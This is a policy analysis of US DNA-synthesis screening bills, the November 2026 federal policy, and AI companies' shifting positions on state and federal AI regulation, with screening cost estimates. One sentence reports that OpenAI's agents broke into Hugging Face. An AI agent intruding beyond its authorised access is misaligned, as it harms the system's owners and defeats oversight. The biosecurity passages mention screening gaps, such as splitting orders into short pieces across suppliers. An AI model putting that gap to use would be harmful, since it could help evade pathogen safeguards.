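S. 3741 went to the Senate Commerce Committee. In April, AIP's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* tracker listed one Democratic co-sponsor and no action since the bill's introduction. When the letter came out, Quartz noted that earlier proposals for mandatory screening had stalled.

A much milder bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act (H.R. 3029), got further, passing the House in July 2026. It would direct NIST to research screening methods and bring government and companies together to write technical standards. The standards would be voluntary, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*. BillTrack50 lists funding of $5 million a year for NIST and shows the bill reaching the Senate on 21 July.

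According to the Congressional Record, one supporter told the House that the bill would create no new regulatory regime. This probably explains much of its success, but it also means the bill can't do what the June signatories wanted, because a provider that refuses to screen today could also ignore a voluntary standard. The two bills would still work well together, because Commerce could not enforce good screening without a reliable way to measure it, and S. 3741 gives NIST many tasks but no funding.

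A more direct counterpart, H.R. 10197, reached the House on 31 August. It aims to improve the security of DNA synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce", and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* shows that it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. In November, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* described this bill and S. 3741 as bipartisan, said each had strengths, and urged their sponsors to combine them.

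The 119th Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then has to start again. Legis1 reported that members of the House biotechnology caucus said they would not push new legislation before the end of the year, although that may not have applied to bills already in committee. The Nuclear Threat Initiative was already aiming for a law early in the next Congress. Commerce would then have a year to write the rules, so even if a law passed quickly, there would be no binding requirements until about early 2028.

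### The November policy for federally funded buyers

On 5 November, before Congress acted, the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, 15 months after the deadline in Trump's May 2025 order. The policy replaced the 2024 Framework. It takes effect in stages and will apply in full from October 2027.

Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more letters with a system that NIST has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

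The biggest improvement over 2024 is outside verification. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test the screening systems and suppliers. The rules on benchtop synthesizers are also much stricter. Each machine must itself block any job that a verified screening system has not authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

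Like the Framework, the policy works through federal funding and does not cover laboratories, companies or individuals that use only private money. The table compares it with the June letter and the Senate bill:

| | June 2026 letter | S. 3741 | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whose purchases** | All buyers in the United States | All buyers in the United States | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding |
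| **Records** | Yes, for no stated period | No explicit requirement | At least eight years |
| **Outside testing of providers** | Not mentioned | Audits and surprise tests | NIST verification and tests |
| **Penalties** | Not mentioned | Court orders and damages against providers | Loss of funding for buyers, for up to five years |
| **Regular review** | Not mentioned | At least every two years | At least every four years |
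| **Who can repeal it** | Not applicable | Congress | Any later president |

The private market may get some protection anyway, because a supplier with both kinds of customer may find it simplest to screen everyone. The White House encourages this, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative found nothing in the policy that requires it. A supplier that sells only to private buyers has even less reason to pay for screening. On the Initiative's reading, the new policy is weaker in one respect than the 2024 Framework, which required complying providers to apply their checks to all customers.

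Certification could also help private buyers with bad intentions identify uncertified suppliers. Grant recipients need to know which suppliers they may use, so the government will probably have to make that information easy to find. A law covering every supplier would largely remove this problem, because none could legally sell in the United States without screening.

Biosecurity specialists interviewed by *Science* magazine welcomed the policy but listed other gaps (reported in Chinese in 王 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have enough money to do so much work in so little time. Esvelt worried about the 50-letter minimum for screening, because an attacker could buy many shorter pieces from different suppliers and join them. S. 3741 sets no minimum length, so Commerce could choose a lower one.

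Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy applies only to new synthesizers. Many laboratories already have older machines, and manufacturers can choose whether to offer a trade-in or buy them back. She also noted that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it. She considered screening necessary but wanted more money for vaccines, hospital preparedness and other measures that would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate.

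### Will screening keep working?

Esvelt's concern about short pieces is becoming more serious. Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds DNA security work and whose two co-founders signed the June letter, called the November policy a big step. But in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, which Sentinel published the next day, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) wrote that new techniques for assembling genomes from short strands had made gene-length screening insufficient by itself. They also thought that AI agents might make many current screening methods inadequate unless developers patched them, and cited SecureBio's pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

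Sentinel's staff are working on ways to screen shorter pieces of DNA and on software that is harder for AI to fool, and they remain optimistic. They also wrote, just as the policy they wanted had arrived, that they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped being effective, which makes their support more credible. The June signatories presented screening as a defense against what better AI might make possible, but the same progress in AI may also weaken screening. A law would need regular updates to keep up, and providers would need early warning from AI developers about new ways to evade their checks. Neither the letter nor S. 3741 calls for AI developers to give that warning.

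Sentinel's own goal is modest. By 2030 it wants more than 80 percent of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent of providers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. An attacker who could identify the remaining companies could order from one of them, so Sentinel also wants enough secrecy that attackers can't easily tell which providers might let an order through. This is sensible, but it conflicts with a public certification system.

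### Rules in other countries

Other governments are also working on DNA synthesis screening. The UK published screening guidance in October 2024 but left compliance voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding rules as part of its Biotech Act. Hopkins also describes an effort in New Zealand.

The June letter asked only for US rules. The AI companies' largest public commitment to biosecurity abroad is the credits and model access that OpenAI and Anthropic promised to the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab. That support is for detecting threats and developing treatments, and is separate from any requirement on British DNA providers.

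A US law could still influence foreign providers that want American customers, as Hopkins argues. The penalties in S. 3741 may not persuade them, because a US court would struggle to collect $750,000 from a company with no American offices or assets. The rule for buyers with federal funds would probably matter more, because a foreign provider that refused to screen could lose the business of most American universities without any court action.

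## Company positions on broad AI legislation, 2024 to 2026

A DNA screening law would regulate DNA companies, so an AI company gives up little by supporting one. Laws that regulate AI developers are a better test of what AI companies will accept. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta argued against the most ambitious of these, California's SB 1047, while Anthropic thought it would probably do more good than harm. A year later, Anthropic endorsed a milder California law, SB 53. OpenAI was still asking for relief from state AI laws in October 2025, but in September 2026 it called for mandatory national regulation.

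In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta largely deserved the criticism that AI companies resist laws that would bind them. That criticism never fit Anthropic well, and by late 2026 it fit OpenAI much less.

| Date | Company | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Google and Meta | Criticized SB 1047 in letters to its author |
| August 2024 | OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047, arguing that weapons risks belong to the federal government |
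| August 2024 | Anthropic | Told California's governor that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs |
| March 2025 | Google | Asked the White House to support overriding state laws on frontier models |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Asked for the same, for companies that joined a voluntary testing program |
| July 2025 | Anthropic | Opposed blocking state AI laws if the federal government failed to act |
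| August 2025 | OpenAI | Asked California to accept federal or European agreements in place of its own requirements |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Endorsed SB 53 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Wrote that the government should have a legal power to block unsafe models |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Called for mandatory national rules and endorsed four California bills |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Signed a voluntary accord with the White House |

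Microsoft's position on a law for AI developers is harder to determine. The company made the 2023 White House commitments, agreed to voluntary federal testing and published a safety framework, and the head of Microsoft AI signed the June 2026 letter on DNA screening, but none of these is a position on such a law.

### SB 1047 and the case for leaving weapons risks to Washington

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 was partly a biosecurity bill. The "critical harms" it aimed to prevent included the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapon "in a manner ..." (R Street Institute, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*). The bill covered only models that took very large resources to develop.

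Under the final version, a developer would have had to write a plan for managing these risks, describe it honestly to the public and undergo audits. The developer would have chosen what went into the plan and could have ignored the auditors' recommendations. But if someone used the model to cause a disaster, for example by making a pathogen, the quality of the plan would have affected whether the developer was liable. The state attorney general could also have asked a court to enforce the law before any harm occurred.

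OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that CBRN risks "have national security implications best managed by the federal government", naming agencies that included the White House science office and the US AI Safety Institute. He argued that if states competed with these agencies for the few people who understood the risks, every government would have less expertise. He also warned that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers and companies out of California.

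The argument about expertise is good, particularly for biology, since a state attorney general's office is unlikely to employ many virologists. Even some people who want states to regulate AI accept part of it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, opposes broad federal preemption, where federal law overrides state law. But he thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

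However, this is an argument for a federal law, and OpenAI did not name one that would have had the same effect. Kwon listed three bills in Congress that OpenAI had endorsed. One would have given the AI Safety Institute formal backing from Congress, another would have widened access to computing for AI research, and the third was about AI education. As he described them, none would have required a developer to reduce the risk that its model could help someone make a weapon. OpenAI also supported President Biden's 2023 executive order. Kwon described the order as containing voluntary commitments, but it required developers to report the results of biological tests.

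Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is a little unfair, since Kwon objected to having state agencies enforce it. But he said almost nothing about whether the safety requirements were sensible.

Anthropic (2024) answered the federal argument the same day, in a letter from Dario Amodei to Governor Gavin Newsom. Amodei agreed that the federal government might in theory be the right body to handle national security risks, but worried that "Congressional action simply will not occur in the necessary window of time". He expected serious misuse of AI in areas such as biology to become possible within one to three years. He suggested that California base its rules on federal guidance. More than two years later, Congress still had not passed a law on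 frontier AI safety.

Anthropic's support was qualified. It had earlier asked for substantial changes, and legislators adopted many of them, including removing a proposed state agency for frontier models and narrowing the state's power to act before any harm occurred. Amodei then wrote that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs but that he was not certain. He still disliked the attorney general's remaining power to seek court orders, some of the whistleblower protections and the short deadlines for reporting incidents.

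Anthropic had also objected to a requirement that cloud computing providers verify their customers. Two years later, Amodei signed a letter asking Congress to require customer verification by DNA providers. The two positions are compatible, because a provider can learn much more from an order for part of a pathogen's genome than from an order for computing time. Still, Anthropic was more alert to the burden of checking customers when it fell on the AI industry's suppliers.

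Anthropic's most useful contribution on SB 1047 was to tell Newsom that companies like itself could feasibly comply. That weakened other companies' claim that the bill would be ruinous. Meta wrote that it would "deter AI innovation in California", according to Local News Matters. Meta executive Rob Sherman told Wiener in a five-page letter that lawmakers "fundamentally misunderstand" the technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Google also sent Wiener its concerns, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint.

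The companies had allies with no obvious commercial interest. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the speaker of the California Assembly that amendments had improved the bill but had left "substantial problems with the underlying construct". The coalition whose letter R Street published went further and called the harms "entirely theoretical", since nobody had used an AI model to cause mass casualties. The lack of a past attack is a weak objection to a law meant to prevent the first one, but it is a fair reason to keep the law's burden low.

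Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and asked a group of academics and industry experts to recommend a different approach.

### SB 53 and a lighter kind of obligation

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relied on disclosure. Anthropic (2025) summarized its requirements when it endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025. Large developers of the most powerful models would have to:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it or face fines
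- publish a summary of their risk assessments before releasing a powerful new model
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days
- give the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally
- protect employees who report violations or serious dangers

The bill's definition of catastrophic risks covered those that could contribute to a mass-casualty incident, which would include a serious biological attack. A developer would therefore have to publish its approach to biological misuse and could not quietly abandon it. But Anthropic's summary describes nothing in the bill that would stop a company from releasing a model that did alarmingly well on a biology test, if the company's own framework allowed it. In 2023 Amodei had wanted the law to prevent such releases.

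SB 53 also required little change from the companies that supported it. Anthropic said that the bill would formalize what it and many competitors already did, and Sen. Scott Wiener's office said that it "codifies these voluntary commitments". The bill still has value because, as Anthropic pointed out, developers in close competition might otherwise be tempted to cut back on safety work and disclosure. A company that intends to keep its commitments benefits when its competitors have to keep theirs, and Twist and IDT supported mandatory DNA screening for the same reason.

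In KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, Amodei explained the change from his "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 by saying that complying with "all these precise tests would be too rigid". That criticism fits the bill's early drafts better than its final one. In August 2024, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill let companies decide the details of their safety plans.

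Anthropic asked for SB 53 to go further by requiring developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards and by letting regulators update the rules. It also worried that the bill's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same as in Biden's order, might miss some powerful models. It would have preferred a federal law, but wrote that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

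On 11 August 2025, OpenAI instead asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's requirements if it had signed a similar agreement elsewhere, such as the European Union's code of practice for AI developers or a safety agreement with a US federal agency like CAISI (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*).

Lehane had a reasonable case for the European code, which he said already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering. Accepting it would have saved companies from writing two versions of the same document. A CAISI agreement would have been a much weaker substitute for state law, because a company could have complied by signing up for voluntary tests whose results it was free to ignore. Lehane was right that federal agencies could do more sophisticated testing than a state could,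 but SB 53 mainly required companies to disclose information to the public, which private testing does not do.

California enacted SB 53 that autumn. A November letter from the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui (2025), which opposed federal preemption, cited favorable reactions from companies that had not championed the bill. OpenAI welcomed "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", and Matsui said Meta was among the companies that thought the law was going in the right direction. By September 2026 Lehane was listing SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported". That is a generous description of OpenAI's position before the law passed, since his August letter neither endorsed nor named the bill.

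### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

OpenAI later supported two similar state laws, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* groups them with SB 53 and says they emphasize transparency and public reporting on catastrophic risk evaluations. The agenda cites CBRN weapons as one reason frontier AI safety matters, whereas in 2024 OpenAI had cited CBRN risks as a reason for states not to regulate it.

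Lehane calls the new approach "reverse federalism". States adopt similar rules, these become a national standard in practice, and Congress eventually writes them into law. This gives OpenAI much of what it had wanted from preemption, since a company that complies with one of these laws should fairly easily comply with the next. The approach also explains how OpenAI could support several state laws while still complaining about a patchwork. It works less well for the company if one state demands much more than the others.

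### The attempts to override state AI laws

In March 2025, as OpenAI and Google were asking the White House for preemption, Axios (2025) wrote that the leading AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to promoting policies that would help them grow and beat China. Congress then considered a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

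A moratorium of that kind would have gone further than the relief OpenAI requested in March. It would have stopped states from regulating AI without putting a federal safety rule in place. The federal government would have had sole charge of weapons risks, as Kwon had wanted, but no duty to address them. Anthropic argued that July that the federal government should not block state laws if it failed to act itself, which was the better position for biosecurity.

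President Trump then tried to do something similar without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose laws were "onerous". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal regulation already overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

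The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that neither the president nor the commission can preempt state law on their own. The pressure may still have had some effect. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) noted that Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. Colorado may also have had other reasons.

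### The FRONTIER Act

The most serious federal proposal was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) appeared on 4 June, the day the AI companies' leaders published their letter on DNA screening. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

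Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a threshold set out in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). BillTrack50 describes two powers that SB 53 lacks:

- The largest developers would have to let licensed independent organizations assess whether their safety frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risks.
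- The secretary of commerce could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Both would be valuable for biosecurity. An assessor could tell a company that its biological safeguards were inadequate, and the government would have clear legal authority to stop the release of a model found to give real help with a weapon. Anthropic had called for a statutory power of this kind in June.

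In exchange, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Scott Peters, one of the Democratic sponsors, praised the bill as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. This is a much better exchange than the one OpenAI proposed in 2025, because the federal duties would be as binding as the limits on the states.

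The bill restricts obligations on AI developers. DNA providers aren't AI developers, so the bill probably wouldn't affect a state law on DNA screening. An AI company could therefore ask Congress to override state AI laws and also encourage states to regulate DNA orders without supporting conflicting bills.

The July version won over some people who wanted strong rules. Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that the bill "deserves a lot of credit", and that in an ideal world federal standards would have passed a year earlier. The industry's response was more mixed. TechNet, an association of technology executives, called the June draft "a constructive starting point" and said the country needed a federal framework for evaluating national security risks. The Computer & Communications Industry Association was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's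 office quoted in support.

### OpenAI's call for mandatory national rules

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI's Lehane wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI had reached a point that "demands more than voluntary commitments" (Lehane, 2026). He asked Congress to act before it adjourned in December. OpenAI wanted binding requirements for the handful of companies with the most capable models, covering tests, independent assessments, cybersecurity and reporting serious incidents. Lehane also wanted governments to set common standards for when AI development should slow down or stop.

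This was a large change from 2025, when Lehane had wanted federal testing to be voluntary. It also addressed the main criticism of Kwon's 2024 letter, since OpenAI was now asking for the kind of federal law that the letter's argument had implied. OpenAI was no longer waiting for that law, and Lehane wrote that until Congress acted, states should "fill the vacuum and raise the bar", which is very close to what Anthropic had told Newsom two years earlier.

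Biological risk does not seem to have led OpenAI to ask for a binding law, although the companies have warned about it for longer than about almost any other danger. OpenAI began treating its models as potentially able to help novices make biological weapons in July 2025, but three months later it was still asking for relief from state laws. Lehane's reasons in 2026 were the abilities of OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, and early signs that AI was speeding up AI research. The post also followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

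OpenAI endorsed four California bills in the same post:

| Bill | What it would do, as Lehane described it |
|---|---|
| SB 813 | Set up a process for designating independent organizations that can assess AI risks |
| AB 1405 | Require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence and transparency |
| SB 1119 | Require age checks, risk assessments, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots |
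| AB 1864 | Require DNA providers and makers of benchtop synthesizers to follow federal screening standards |

AB 1864 is the clearest case of OpenAI backing a specific screening bill rather than only screening in general. A state law requiring every provider in its jurisdiction to follow federal standards could also cover private buyers, whom the November federal policy leaves out.

OpenAI took little risk with these endorsements, because all four bills had already passed the legislature. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 the same day Lehane published his post, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, so OpenAI's support probably made no difference to either. As Lehane describes them, those two bills also regulate auditing organizations without requiring frontier developers to hire them. His support for independent audits in a Massachusetts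 bill is better evidence of OpenAI's position, because legislators were still considering that bill and it would put a new duty on companies like OpenAI.

Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the California bills. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*, a syndicated report, called the new position a reversal and said that OpenAI had lobbied against some of the bills.

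The same report cited technology companies' heavy lobbying and political contributions as one reason Congress finds it so hard to regulate them. A company's political spending can contradict its public statements and is harder to reverse. If OpenAI or its leaders want Congress to pass a binding law, the candidates and groups they fund should support one too.

Critics close to the White House complained instead that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted rules that would protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. The proposals don't fit this very well, because Lehane wanted to exempt startups and small developers and to avoid restricting open models, and SB 53 also spares smaller companies. But a growing competitor would face the full cost once it reached the frontier, when the established companies would already have the staff and procedures.

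### The White House accord

On 29 September, less than three weeks after Lehane's post, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

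The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, like the promises seven AI companies made to the Biden White House in 2023, but it usefully adds an outside auditor. For biological risk, the accord's value depends on whether a company asks the auditor to examine its biology tests and safeguards, and on whether the public learns the result.

Signing the accord was consistent with OpenAI's request for a law, because Lehane had said that the company would work on voluntary standards while Congress deliberated, and that these should add to mandatory rules, not replace them. The danger is that legislators will treat the accord as a reason to wait. Signing is weaker evidence that Google and Meta have changed their positions, since a company that opposes binding rules could sign as easily as one that wants them.

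### Where federal legislation stood in December 2026

The midterm elections in November gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would override weaker state laws but let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), the revision would also expand incident reporting and add audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models, and Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. She had not released the full text.

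A federal floor would be good for safety because no state would have to weaken its rules, but it would be less attractive to companies that want a single standard. Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, said at a debate on 1 December that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the industry wanted a consistent national approach. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that Congress could provide one by matching the strongest state protections. Fiefia criticized the proposal to preempt state laws for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI".

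Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found support in both parties for mandatory safety rules for frontier developers, but described the scope and timing of any law as uncertain because of divided government. Trump would have to sign it, and his administration has spent a year trying to limit what states can require of AI companies.

The revised bill will be a hard test for OpenAI in particular, because Trahan's version would give the company the mandatory national rules it asked for without the protection from state laws that it spent much of 2025 requesting. Lehane promised that OpenAI would support serious proposals "even when they are not exactly what we would have designed". In September he did not name a federal bill or say whether a national law should override stricter state ones.

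## What the requests cost, and who pays

DNA providers and their customers would pay for a DNA screening law, taxpayers would pay for biodefense programs, and AI companies would pay most of the cost of laws on testing or transparency.

The most detailed cost figures are for screening. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) estimated what a mandate would cost Europe over ten years. Prices and wages differ in the United States, but providers there do the same work. The costs of the other requests are harder to estimate, so most of their entries in this table are descriptions.

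| Request | Who pays directly | Size of the cost | Who gains | What an AI company gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mandatory DNA screening** | DNA providers, then customers through prices and delays | About €660 million a year in the EU, including lost research (RAND) | The public, providers that already screen, sellers of screening software | Almost nothing |
| **Biodefense spending** | Taxpayers | £165 million promised in the UK; OpenAI put no price on its 2026 requests | The public, health agencies, biodefense startups, AI companies that supply them | Only the grants, credits and investments it chooses to give |
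| **Voluntary testing of AI models** | AI companies and government testers | Mainly staff time and computing | Officials, who learn what models can do; companies, which get expert advice | Some secrecy, but not the final decision on release |
| **Required testing** | AI companies, plus a regulator | Modest if a company only has to run tests; possibly months of lost sales if a model has to pass | The public, and developers that already test carefully | The freedom to skip tests and, under a stricter law, to release a model that fails |
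| **Transparency laws** | AI companies | Mainly legal and staff time | The public, regulators, employees who report problems | The freedom to change its safety policy quietly |

AI companies that buy synthetic DNA for their own experiments would pay slightly more for it, as other customers would.

### Software is cheap, and staff are expensive

A provider can check sequences without paying for software. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) lists three free tools: SecureDNA, SeqScreen Nano, and the Common Mechanism from the biosecurity nonprofit IBBIS. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) claims that no provider in 2026 can credibly call sequence screening too expensive or technically infeasible. IFP wants a mandate, but the free tools make its claim hard to dispute.

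Checking customers costs more, because someone has to look up the buyer's institution, email domain, publications and any sanctions. *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (Acelas et al., 2026) tested this on 41 customer profiles paired with simulated orders for dangerous sequences. According to a summary of the preprint, a manual check cost $14.04 per customer, or about 16 minutes of work at the assumed wage of $54 an hour.

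AI assistance cut the cost to $1.18, including human review of the result. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed 90 percent of the checks, compared with about 80 percent for human screeners. The models did worse on some customers. For example, they missed more warning signs with researchers in China, who often use personal email addresses. The test covered only 41 profiles, so it is too early to assume that a busy provider would save as much.

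AI companies could in principle earn money by selling models for these checks, but very little. Gathering the information cost an average of 23 cents per customer, and part of that paid for web searches, so a million checks would bring in less than $230,000.

### A worked example

A simple formula gives the direct cost of screening an order:

**Cost per order = automated check + (share of orders flagged × review hours × hourly wage)**

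Several of the inputs below are assumptions:

- **Price of the order: $80 (assumption).** This is for a gene of 1,000 letters at 8 cents each. Langenkamp, in *Clarifying DNA Screening*, gives a price of 7 to 9 cents a letter, but his figure is undated and current prices may be lower.
- **Automated check: $1.40 (assumption).** Customer checks cost roughly ten times as much as sequence screening, so this is a tenth of the $14.04 for a manual customer check.
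- **Review time: 2 hours per flagged order (assumption).** This covers examining the sequence and contacting the customer.
- **Wage: $54 an hour.** Acelas and colleagues based this on salaries advertised by a large DNA provider.

A flagged order would thus cost $108 to review, close to the €100 RAND assumed for a legitimacy check. Compliance staff whom RAND consulted predicted that providers would flag 0.5 to 4 percent of orders under new rules.

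| Share flagged | Automated check | Staff review, averaged over all orders | Total per order | Share of the $80 price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $1.40 | $0.54 | $1.94 | 2% |
| 1% | $1.40 | $1.08 | $2.48 | 3% |
| 4% | $1.40 | $4.32 | $5.72 | 7% |
| 10% (pessimistic assumption) | $1.40 | $10.80 | $12.20 | 15% |

Staff review becomes the larger cost once a provider flags more than about 1.3 percent of its orders, so the share flagged matters more than the price of the software. That share depends partly on the rules, such as the federal guidance to compare 50 letters at a time instead of 200. Battelle's *Why Screen Sequences 200 bp at a Time?* warns that comparing fewer than 200 letters at a time tends to produce more matches, probably including more false alarms, which take time and money to review. Battelle knows this problem well because it sells screening software, but better software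 could reduce the problem.

The formula leaves out identity checks on customers whose orders aren't flagged. A full manual check for every order would add another $14.04, or 18 percent of the price, while an AI-assisted check would add 1.5 percent. These are upper limits, because many customers order repeatedly and a provider doesn't need to redo the whole check each time.

Screening is a bigger problem for cheap orders because it takes a larger share of the price. A 300-letter piece would cost $24 at the same price per letter, and with 4 percent of orders flagged, screening would cost nearly a quarter of that. Falling DNA prices also raise that share, as Weathers warned.

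### Why the full cost is higher

RAND estimated that a European mandate would cost providers and researchers about 20 percent of what the EU spends on synthetic DNA and RNA, well above most of the results in the worked example. RAND also counted researchers' paperwork, and the lawyers, managers and monitoring that a company needs once screening is legally required. It put these indirect costs at one to three times the direct ones, using a Canadian estimate of how regulation in general affects productivity. DNA companies may differ from the average Canadian firm, so this part is fairly speculative.

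RAND's average annual costs for a mandate break down as follows:

| Who bears the cost | What it covers | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Providers, who may pass it on to customers | Screening and compliance | €270 million |
| Researchers | Paperwork and changes to purchasing | €69 million |
| The wider economy | Legitimate research that is delayed, changed, moved abroad or dropped | €310 million |
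| National governments | Inspections and enforcement | €17 million |
| EU institutions | Coordination | €1.5 million |

The total could plausibly range from €150 million to €1.7 billion. RAND's summary gives central estimates of €1 billion for the annual cost and €4.6 billion for the net benefit, and describes the benefit as an average. Its detailed results show that both figures are for 2036, when the market will be larger. The ten-year averages are €660 million for the cost and €3.5 billion for the net benefit.

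Using the average estimates, Europe would gain about €6 for every €1 spent. A similar British study, cited by Hovde and colleagues, estimated a gain of £3.50 for every £1. Both estimates depend on the value of preventing a rare catastrophe. RAND assumed at least a 1 percent chance each year of a human-caused pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, based on a survey of forecasters. If the true chance were below 0.06 percent, the costs would exceed the benefits. Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA screening, commissioned the RAND study, but RAND published its main assumptions and offers the full model on request.

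RAND estimated that a rule covering only EU-funded research, similar in design to the US policy of November 2026, would be cheaper than a mandate, at €140 million a year, but would stop 6 percent of attacks rather than 35 percent. Most of the remaining attackers would succeed by buying from foreign suppliers.

### What researchers lose

The higher price would hardly matter to most laboratories. Synthetic DNA usually takes up less than 1 percent of a research budget, according to RAND, so even a 20 percent increase would add at most 0.2 percent to research costs.

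False alarms are more annoying. RAND expected providers to release 95 to 99 percent of flagged orders after review, which would leave 10 to 110 wrongly refused orders in every 100,000, compared with fewer than 1 today. The rate would rise because a mandate would give providers reason to refuse doubtful orders, while they now face little legal risk if they ship a dangerous one.

Some researchers would also stop ordering because of the price or fear of legal trouble, and a few might move their work abroad. RAND estimated that orders would fall by 0.6 percent in total and that each lost order would cost the EU about €1,000, with a plausible range of €100 to €3,100. An order might be for a routine experiment or a promising drug, which may explain the wide range.

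Most orders pass automated screening without delay. If questions about an order add two days, the delay is tolerable for a gene that normally takes a week, but it triples the wait for a short strand that could have arrived in 24 hours.

Uncertainty about what counts as adequate screening makes delays worse. Nearly all the providers and scientists whom Hovde and colleagues interviewed called this uncertainty the biggest burden of screening. Providers didn't know how much to spend, and scientists couldn't predict which orders a company would question or what documents it would accept. A clear legal standard could therefore offset some of the cost of a mandate.

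Hovde and colleagues also suggest giving approved screening companies a secure list of institutions registered to work with dangerous pathogens, so their researchers could avoid repeated checks. This would help the people whose work most often triggers alarms. But someone at one of those institutions could misuse the exemption, so providers would still need to confirm who placed the order.

### Large and small providers

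A mandate also has fixed costs, which are the main reason it could be harder on small companies. If we assume a provider spends $200,000 a year on a compliance officer, audits and legal advice, a company with a million orders a year would pay 20 cents per order, while one with 5,000 would pay $40, half the price of the $80 gene.

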